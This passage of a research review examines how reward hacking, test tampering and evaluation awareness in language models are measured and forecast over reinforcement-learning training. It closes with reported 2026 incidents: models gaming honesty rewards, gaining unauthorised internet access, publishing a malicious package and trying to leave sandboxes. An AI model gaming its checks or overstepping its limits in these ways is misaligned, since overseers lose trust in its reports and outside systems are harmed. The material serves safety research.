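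The later fall is clearer. GPT-4o flagged answers to 13 prompts at the first checkpoint but not at the last, and answers to three prompts at the last but not at the first. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 2 percent of the time. Alparslan and colleagues give two p-values for their main test of this fall, 0.015 and 0.009, but both support the same conclusion.

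The two graders seem to have disagreed about whether the behaviour occurred at all. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, their agreement rate exactly equals the share of answers that GPT-4o did not flag, and the two figures are close at the other six. We would expect this pattern if Gemini flagged almost nothing at any checkpoint. Agreement was highest on the final answers. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that these were easier to classify, but agreement would also be highest there if GPT-4o flagged fewer of them. The behaviour's apparent rise and fall may therefore depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgement. Human labels for a sample from each stage would show which grader was right.

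Two details of the setup could also have influenced the result. The researchers used only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token (a word or word fragment). A small shift in probabilities can change such an answer completely, so a gradual change in the model may look abrupt. They also cut off every answer after 1,024 tokens. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, later answers might have ended before the model reached a decision, leaving GPT-4o less to flag. Counting the answers that hit the limit at each checkpoint would test this.

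### Missing declines and false revivals

The retreat from cheating in Wu and Tang's runs lasted 15 steps. If a dip that long could begin at any time, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps gives a 30 percent chance of catching it. Getting at least two checkpoints inside the dip requires saving one about every seven steps. It takes less compute to run the detector on the rollouts that training produces anyway, as Wu and Tang did. The OLMo checkpoints are 25 to 75 steps apart at first but as much as 325 steps apart later, so a short revival late in training could easily have gone unnoticed.

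Averaging across runs can make a behaviour seem to return when it did not return in any run. Suppose one run cheats only between steps 50 and 100 and another only between steps 150 and 200. Their average cheating rate rises to 50 percent, falls to zero and rises to 50 percent again, though neither run resumed cheating after it stopped. Plotting each run separately avoids this error.

A changing mix of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a model tampers with tests on 40 percent of hard problems and 2 percent of easy ones throughout training. If the share of hard problems goes from 80 to 20 percent and back to 80, the overall rate falls from about 32 to 10 percent and then returns to 32, even though the policy hasn't changed. On a fixed set of problems, the rate would stay constant.

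An average can hide change even when the prompts are fixed. Between OLMo's first checkpoint and step 800, the share of flagged answers fell only from 25 to 22 percent. But 12 prompts stopped producing flagged answers and 10 others started, so GPT-4o's verdict changed on more than a quarter of the test prompts.

It is hard to judge from one run whether a pattern will recur. If all five independent runs show a pattern, as Wu and Tang's did, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 55 percent of such runs would show it. With a single run, that lower bound falls to 5 percent. Alparslan and colleagues had only one run of OLMo to study, as did anyone else who relied on its released checkpoints.

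A broad category can also make two different strategies look like one behaviour that disappeared and returned, as "rewrites the tests" would in Wu and Tang's runs. Counting each strategy separately, as well as the broad category, avoids this.

### Thresholds and sudden jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because researchers score them as all or nothing. The same can happen during reinforcement learning. Suppose a cheat requires five correct steps in a row, and the policy gets steadily better at each one:

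| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the cheat |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Counting only completed cheats would show almost nothing and then a steep rise, while measuring the individual steps would show steady progress much earlier.

Some jumps remain under a smoother measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tests stayed near chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. Both papers are about abilities from pre-training, so they don't show how often strategies change abruptly in reinforcement learning. A jump that appears in both kinds of measure is better evidence of an abrupt change than one that depends on a cut-off.

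A cut-off can also exaggerate a change. In the OLMo study, the share of flagged answers rose by 84 percent from the first checkpoint to the peak, while the average score rose by 39 percent.

### When the model recognises the test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests it recognises, a falling rate of misconduct may mean only that it is recognising more tests.

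In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also gives causal evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly.

Suppose a model never cheats in tests it recognises but cheats in 20 percent of the others. The measured cheating rate is then 20 percent multiplied by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. If the share it recognises rises from 2 to 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls from 19.6 to 15.9 percent, even though the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. An increase of that size could explain a modest decline, but for the measured rate to fall to 2 percent, the model would have to recognise 90 percent of the tests.

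This calculation requires the true share of recognised tests, which is hard to measure. Researchers usually look for remarks about being tested in the model's output, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared such remarks with a probe in six open models. The probe separated evaluation prompts from ordinary user requests with an AUC above 70 percent at the best layer of every model. But its scores hardly predicted which answers would contain signs of awareness, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In most models, the correlation was no higher than for a random direction.

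This doesn't prove that the models hid their awareness, because the evaluation prompts came from standard tests and the others from real conversations, so the probe may partly have picked up differences in topic or style. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B and Qwen3-8B towards the "evaluation" side, signs of awareness became more common, which suggests that the probe's direction is related to the behaviour in these models.

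Their data also show how much the definition matters. GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each stage of Olmo3-32B on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 meant weak or ambiguous signs of awareness, 2 explicit awareness and 3 a deliberate change of strategy:

| Stage of Olmo3-32B | Any sign of awareness | Explicit awareness or change of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any later training | 0.90% | 0.53% |
| After example answers | 3.37% | 0.07% |
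| After preference pairs | 3.83% | 0.13% |
| Final model | 6.10% | 0.13% |

Awareness rose almost sevenfold by the looser definition but fell by the stricter one, although the second comparison is based on only 16 answers at the first stage and 4 at the last. Heidari and colleagues also told the grader to choose the lower category when in doubt, so the figures may be too low.

A model may recognise a test without showing it, so leaving out every rollout with signs of test awareness doesn't remove the effect of recognition on the counts. Comparing the trend in obvious tests with the trend in tasks built from real use is a better check. If the rate of bad behaviour falls in both, recognition is a less likely explanation. If it falls only in the obvious tests, the model may have learned to behave well only when it recognises a test.

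### A minimal protocol

A record of a behaviour over training should let someone else tell a real change from a measurement error. The following steps would be enough for most purposes:

1. Before training, write down a narrow definition of each known strategy, a broad category that includes all of them, and the thresholds for emergence, decline and revival.
2. Test every checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit. Include some tasks taken from real use.
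3. Save checkpoints at most half as far apart as the shortest episode of interest, and run the detector on training rollouts in between.
4. Choose the sample size from the lowest rate that matters, and spread the rollouts over many tasks.
5. Use two different kinds of detector. Have people label flagged and unflagged rollouts from early, middle and late training, and publish the error rates for each period.
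6. Publish counts and uncertainty ranges that allow for repeated answers to the same task. Where a behaviour has a continuous score, plot it next to the thresholded rate.
7. Repeat the run with several random seeds, ideally at least five, and plot each one separately.
8. Record signs of evaluation awareness at every checkpoint.
9. Keep the rollouts, so that when a new variant of the behaviour turns up, researchers can search the earlier checkpoints for it.

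## Can a behaviour's appearance be forecast before training starts?

A forecast has to rely on what researchers can measure before training, namely the starting model, the tasks and the settings of the run. Counting behaviours in training rollouts detects them only after they have appeared. If the starting model already shows a behaviour occasionally, researchers can count it before training, but they cannot do this for a behaviour that is new.

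### The "aha moment"

In January 2025, DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the training used GRPO and rewarded correct answers in a fixed format. R1-Zero's answers became longer and more accurate. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had just written, often after a word like "wait", and said this reflection emerged from the reinforcement learning.

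Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions and found that the model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections weren't necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models even earlier, during pre-training, and found throughout that when given reasoning that led to a wrong answer, they could sometimes correct it.

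In the same year, Gandhi and colleagues named four habits that enable a model to improve. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes three of them: checking intermediate results, revising a method after an error, and splitting a problem into smaller steps. The fourth was backward chaining, or working back from the goal. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), Gandhi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning habits that the starting model already has. This suggests we could forecast which of these habits will grow by looking for them before training.

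The forecast often fails for the word "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted it in 120 models and checkpoints. Four of their cases show how little the starting rate settles:

| Starting model and training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | Accuracy on maths problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe | 0, then below 0.01 | 10.8%, then 91.4% |
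| Qwen3-4B, General-Reasoner recipe | below 0.01, then 0.29 | 71.2%, then 79.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, its developers' recipe | 5.1, then 12.7 | 52.3%, then 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught to write "Wait" on 512 examples | 7.5, then 0 | 41.0%, then 77.6% |

The first row is typical of models that almost never use "wait" before reinforcement learning. The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of 18 such runs, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. The exception, shown in the second row, may have learned some use of the word from its pre-training data. In OLMo-3, "wait" became common before reinforcement learning began, during a stage of training on text that included worked reasoning.

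The last row is the hardest to forecast. Its model wrote "wait" more often than OLMo-3 did at the start, yet the word disappeared during reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues suspected that a limit on answer length was the cause, but the word also disappeared in a control run with a much higher limit. The training recipe can also change the result for the same starting model. After 400 steps, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 1.58 times as often as before under its developers' recipe, but 0.81 times as often under Kou and colleagues' recipe. These figures count only the word, and a model can reconsider a step without writing it.

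### New abilities or old ones made common

Researchers have the same dispute about the ability to solve problems. They often measure this ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Yue and colleagues used this measure with large k, among others, to argue in 2025 that trained models often stay within the limits of the starting model. An invented test with two problems, A and B, shows how a model can get better at one attempt and worse at many:

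| | Solves A | Solves B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 64% |

Verma's *What Broke & Why* reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, a small drop equal to one problem on a test of 30. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looks inside the network and reaches a similar conclusion, that training changed which answers the model gave but not how the network represented errors in arithmetic.

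There is also evidence on the other side. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the starting model had failed to solve became solvable during training. Updates restricted to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's level. (Those attempts were presumably separate from the training groups, since a group with no successes produces no learning signal in GRPO.) Updates on problems the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of network activity whose link to reasoning was undetectable at the first checkpoints and clear by the end. It interprets them as abilities built from scratch, though they may have been present earlier but too weak to detect.

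Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, offer a compromise based on a trillion-parameter model. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, which they call discovery. It then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing, which they call sharpening. But they describe the discovered reasoning patterns as dormant in the starting model, and write that pre-training sets a rigid upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve. So their "discovery" is fairly close to what the other camp means by amplification.

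*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) still calls the debate active, and better data may not end it. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny, so strictly speaking no answer is new. Whether a problem counts as unsolvable depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 6 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) and a 64 percent chance in 1,024 (pass@1024). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a gain on such measures doesn't prove that the model has found a new strategy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the starting model suited the task.

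For a forecast, the useful question is how often a rare behaviour will earn reward during the run.

### Counting successes in advance

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a puzzle world in which they could calculate this. An agent has to open a locked chest and finds a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of games the lock has changed, so that only the hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the chance that the lock has changed is

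0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%.

With one attempt left, the hammer therefore wins 57 percent of the time and the key 35 percent, so the agent should switch.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games, varying how often the games showed a switch after two failures. They then trained the models further with GRPO, using nine pairs of obstacles and tools. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions that followed two failures, nine of ten runs with small GRPO groups learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and GRPO reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

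Most runs learned everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine obstacles, 138 for none and 19 for some. This outcome looked random until the researchers counted successful groups, meaning groups of attempts at one problem in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If q is the chance that a single attempt does so and N is the group size, then

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

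The expected number of successful groups was calculated from the starting model, before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch when this number was 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was 80.

An invented example shows why the researchers count groups instead of attempts. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, 5 percent of the problems have a changed lock, and q is 2 percent on those and zero on the rest. The run can expect about 102 winning switches whatever the group size, but they fall into fewer groups when the groups are large:

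| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 99 |
| 64 | 80 | 58 |
| 256 | 20 | 20 |

In the actual experiment, nine of ten runs with groups of 4 took off, compared with one of ten with groups of 256, although both group sizes had the same number of attempts.

The count also implied that the rarest behaviours needed a longer run. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no earlier run had learned, and the count predicted 15.1. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted their curve to all 400 runs with this recipe, probably including these 20.

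The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle. Lower learning rates raised it two- to threefold, and a formula fitted to a range of training recipes failed on recipes outside it. The largest model tested had 85 million parameters. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, but that model couldn't yet play whole games reliably.

### How far the starting rate predicts cheating

Cheating should follow the same logic, and Jessica Li's experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) partly confirm it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to write stories about an ancient forest, and the reward secretly favoured stories with a particular word. Each word had its own run of 100 steps:

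| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of them had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order is what one would expect. At step 100, "Tuesday" was in 47.7 percent of the stories and still rising, so its rarity had delayed its rise but not prevented it. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to emerge, but six words are too few to establish that.

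The figures for the rarest words are also imprecise. All six shares match whole numbers of stories out of 640. If the sample was 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent, so the true order of the three words might be different.

Li's other experiments show that the starting rate can't be the whole explanation. She rewarded the word "silver" while the model wrote texts that had to meet up to nine requirements, such as using no commas. She kept the starting model, the prompts and the hidden reward the same, and changed only how the visible requirements were scored. "Silver" reached half of the answers after 38 steps when the model had to meet every requirement to score, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the score was the average of seven requirements and could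 improve gradually. As in Wu and Tang's experiments, cheating had less competition when the model rarely earned reward honestly.

*SimHack* found an even less consistent relationship between how often a model hacked before training and how soon it reached onset. A model that hacked more often at the start could take longer than one that hacked less. This may be partly because the paper's main experiment counts failed attempts to weaken the tests as hacks. A high starting rate could consist largely of attempts that earn no reward, which training would make rarer. The count of successful groups avoids this problem because it includes only attempts that succeed.

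### Simulating a run

*SimHack* therefore simulates the whole run. For each training task, its simulator tracks only the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else, and it leaves out the language model. The method works in five steps.

1. The starting model answers every task many times, 1,024 times each in the main experiment. The shares of correct, hacking and other answers become the initial probabilities.
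2. The simulator takes the tasks that the recipe schedules for the next training step and draws a batch of answers, for example 16 per task, at random from these probabilities.
3. It works out which answers scored above or below their group's average, as GRPO does, and uses a fitted rule to adjust the probabilities of all tasks, including those not in the batch.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of the run. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.
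5. It simulates the run 100 times, which gives a range of likely onsets.

The fitted rule works with log-odds. For each task, the simulator stores a number Δ for how far training has shifted the log-odds of hacking against "other", and another for correct answers. Leaving out some smoothing, each step changes Δ by

step size × (A × Δ + b).

Both A and b depend on the batch. A amplifies the shift that training has already produced when it is positive, and shrinks that shift when it is negative. The term b adds a shift regardless of any earlier one. Every Δ is zero at first, so only b can start the hacking. The b term also spreads hacking from one task to others, because the simulator learns how strongly a hack on each task affects the other tasks.

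Suppose 20 percent of the answers to a task are correct, 1 percent are hacks and 79 percent are neither, and a batch adds 0.5 to Δ for hacking. Hacks then rise to 1.6 percent of answers, and the chance that the next 16 answers include at least one rises from 15 to 23 percent. An early lucky draw makes the next one more likely, which is why simulated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different times, as real runs do.

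The researchers need some real training runs to fit the rule, but these can be runs of a smaller model, which take less compute. They used ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, to forecast runs of the 4-billion-parameter version.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers collected 325 runs over 33 recipes, with more than 19 million answers to LeetCode problems. In most runs the model could rewrite the tests, as in Wu and Tang's study. In 20 runs it could instead pass by giving the right output only for the examples in the prompt. For the main test, they held out eight recipes for the larger model, each with ten runs that differed in random seed. The recipes varied in task order, number of answers per task and learning rate.

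For comparison, the researchers also used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five:

| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual order of the recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss in predicting the onset that 20% of runs reach earliest | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulation can predict a recipe's onset better than five real runs of that recipe, because the median of five runs is noisy when onset varies a lot, and the simulator averages over 100 attempts.

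One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both predicted its median onset exactly, but most of its runs, real and simulated, probably never reached the threshold. The researchers record the last training step as the onset of any such run. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent and the other method's is 26.9 percent, so the simulator is still about twice as accurate.

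The last row of the table matters most for deciding when to stop a run, because a cautious developer worries about early onsets. On that measure, the simulator was hardly better than five real runs, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes. The correlation is based on only eight recipes, so by the usual approximation its true value could be between about 0.4 and 0.97.

The method saves less computing time than it first appears to. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and a single run of the larger model took about 49. But the method requires about a million answers (1,024 for each of the 992 problems), roughly as many as 20 full training runs generate. Answering takes less computing than training, and one set of answers serves every recipe with the same starting model. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly when developers want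 to compare many recipes.

A small model's behaviour may also fail to predict a large one's. Tang and colleagues had to add a special reward before their model with 104 billion parameters would structure its reasoning and check its own work. The version with a trillion parameters did both without that reward. A forecast fitted to the smaller model could have missed this. The step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in *SimHack* is a much easier test.

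The simulator and the puzzle experiment varied group size differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. More answers per task led to earlier cheating in the simulator, but *SimHack* kept the number of tasks per step fixed, so larger groups also meant more answers overall. In the puzzle experiment, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fixed the total number of attempts, so larger groups meant fewer problems.

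### Choosing a safer order of tasks

The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of the training tasks. They designed several orders by hand, simulated them, and trained real models on the four most promising. They compared these with four standard orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. On average, onset came 96.6 percent later with the selected orders, so the models trained for almost twice as long before half of their answers were hacks. The share of honest correct answers, measured before onset, was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a correlation of 0.79.

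This is the best evidence that such forecasts can be useful, but it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the simulator. The designers intended all of their orders to delay hacking, and perhaps any of them would have done so. Training a few of the orders that the simulator ranked lowest would settle this. Delaying hacking also helps a developer who stops training before it starts, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

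### A theoretical forecast for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, attempts to forecast, without any training data, when training would favour reward-seeking over learning to do each task well. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about how its work will be graded and acts on that reasoning.

Its mathematical model extends the replicator equation with skills that improve through practice. It tracks how often the policy reasons about grading, how well it does when it reasons this way, and how well it does otherwise (its ordinary skill). On a single task, reasoning about grading can win if it works better from the start and ordinary skill doesn't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster than ordinary skill. With many tasks, what the policy learns on one carries over to others. More varied training then favours reasoning about grading if it carries over at least as well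 as ordinary skill and gives an advantage on average.

This leads to a scaling law in which the rarer reward-seeking is in the starting model, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. The relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. As a hypothetical example, if making reward-seeking 100 times rarer meant that training needed 10 times as many kinds of task, making it 10,000 times rarer would mean that training needed 100 times as many.

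Readers raised several objections to the post. One said it doesn't account for how hard skills are to acquire. If reward-seeking only works on top of ordinary skill at each task, a model may gain more by improving that skill. If reward-seeking makes many separate skills unnecessary, it could become dominant no matter how rare it was at first. Another reader thought that task-specific motives might lead a model to the best strategy more readily than thoughts about reward. A third argued that the post confuses whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. This last objection matters in practice because researchers can't measure a behaviour's starting rate until they agree on what to count.

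The post acknowledges that many of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that practice at ordinary problem-solving doesn't help a reward-seeking model. It proposes testing the law on language models that researchers have given different starting rates and skills. Until someone runs that test, the law provides a hypothesis about the direction of an effect, but no date or threshold for a real run.

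### Behaviours without a category

All of these methods require someone to name the behaviour first. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count one specified action, Li counts one specified word, and the simulator in *SimHack* puts all hacks in a single category. That simulator can forecast that hacking will reach half of the answers, but not which new hack will cause the increase. If the larger model develops a hack that never appeared in the smaller one, the reference runs contain no information about how that hack spreads.

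A cheat that the detector misses causes a further error. In the experiments with visible examples, an answer counts as a hack only if it passes all the examples and fails every hidden test. Suppose a program hard-codes the answers to the examples and otherwise returns 0, which is correct for one hidden test. The detector labels this answer "other", although it earns the full reward. Real training reinforces it, but the simulator does not model how "other" answers affect later behaviour. The forecast could therefore be wrong from the first such answer onward, yet still seem accurate if researchers checked it with the same detector.

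Researchers could measure this weakness by hiding a known cheat, such as hard-coding outputs, from the detector. They would relabel every answer that uses the cheat as "other", fit the simulator again and see how much its error grows. They could also have people read a sample of high-scoring "other" answers from the reference runs and add a category when the same trick keeps turning up.

### Forecasting a decline or a revival

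The published tests all concern behaviours becoming common. *SimHack* defines onset as the first time hacking reaches half of the answers, so its headline figures don't cover what happens afterwards. The fitted rule allows hacking to decline, and the researchers plot simulated and real hacking rates over whole runs, but they don't score the simulator on declines or returns.

The simulator would probably be a poor model of the three-phase rebound that Wu and Tang observed. Under its definition, most of the early rewrites that kept a few checks would count as hacks because they test less than the official tests, and so would the later rewrites that always pass. The simulator stores one probability for both, so it can't represent a shift from a version that fails to one that works. If the early rewrites ever made up half of the answers, it would also record the onset in the first phase and never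 record the return.

The puzzle experiment comes closest to testing revival. In runs that failed to learn the switch, training had often made the hammer even rarer. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued training such runs, 21 of 30 learned the switch, compared with nine of ten that started from the original model. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. The 21 successful runs show that a rare action can recover after training has made it rarer, but this isn't a full revival because the switch had never been common in those runs.

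The same count could forecast a real revival. Researchers would first train a model until it switches reliably, then stop rewarding switching and save checkpoints as it becomes rarer. From each checkpoint they would calculate how many successful groups to expect if switching were rewarded again, record the predicted chance of a return, and only then restore the reward. The hardest part is measuring a residual probability too small to show up in samples, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues already have a method for this. They read off the probability the model gives to the hammer at each decision, which works down to about one in 100,000.

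That would be harder with a habit of speech like "wait", which can appear at almost any point in an answer. Kou and colleagues taught a model to use the word, and reinforcement learning then erased it. Afterwards they found no occurrence in about 3 million tokens, which rules out a rate much above one in a million. We can't tell from this whether the model would need ten successes or ten thousand to start using the word again.

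## What can a training record say about behaviour after release?

A developer who has tracked a behaviour through training knows how often it occurs in a set of tests. After release, what matters is how often it occurs among users. If q(s) is how often the released model shows the behaviour in situation s, and d(s) is now the share of real uses in which that situation arises, the expected number of occurrences in N uses is

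N × Σ d(s) × q(s).

A training record shows how often earlier versions of the model showed a behaviour across the mix of situations in the tests. It predicts behaviour after release only if four conditions hold. The released model has to be the one the researchers measured. The tests have to include the situations users will create, in known proportions. The model has to behave the same way over a long session as in a short test. And the sample has to be large enough to catch rare behaviours. Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are relevant to all four conditions.

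### Assessment while training is under way

Anthropic noticed only late in training how readily Claude Sonnet 3.7 exploited flaws in its scoring, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Besides the blackmail in fictional dilemmas, that assessment found that the models gave in more easily to harmful system prompts and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

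Assessment during training is most useful when the developer can still return to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, a model in training called Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments (the training tasks together with their scoring). A habit may persist after its reward is removed, so returning to a checkpoint that never had it is safer than continuing to train the later model. Developers can do this without forecasting the model's later behaviour if they detect the habit soon enough.

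*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes it harder to argue rigorously about a model than about an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

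By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Test results also led OpenAI to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that it was withholding the model, which Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, had reported in September did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

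Some of the evidence comes from smaller models. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would delay its largest planned run while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. That evidence helps only if the large model behaves like the small ones. This may not hold, since Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model developed habits that a smaller version learned only with an extra reward.

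A model can also cause harm before anyone considers releasing it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

Outside evaluators are due to get access to checkpoints. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed limits for the whole industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems,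 and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does.

### Incidents that the audits missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to hack a fictional company, and it kept writing throughout that it was in a simulation. It registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all of them run by security firms that scan new software. The model then used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter a real company's database.

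Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had described milder forms of the two failings it identified, recklessness and biased reasoning, in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. But the audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

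A search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have had internet access found the first three incidents, which consisted of six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that reproduced the circumstances, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers several models and many kinds of exercise, while the second comes from an automated auditor that tries to provoke misconduct. Even so, the gap suggests that the behaviour was common in one unusual situation and rare elsewhere. A few dozen runs of a test that recreated that situation would have revealed it, but more runs of the existing tests probably would not have.

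A second set of simulations covered ordinary programming, data and machine-learning tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was working:

| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
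| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in all its simulations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. With only eight models, chance could hide a moderate correlation, and Anthropic warns that the exact order depends on details of the auditor. Still, a model's rank in one test would not have helped predict its rank in the other, although both tests measure how far a model will go to finish an impossible task.

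Audits are probably better at catching a model that misbehaves in many situations than one that misbehaves only in certain contexts. Anthropic's January 2026 study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested its methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly. By contrast, The Decoder reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model seemed aligned in chat after further training but remained misaligned when programming.

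### What the checkpoints revealed afterwards

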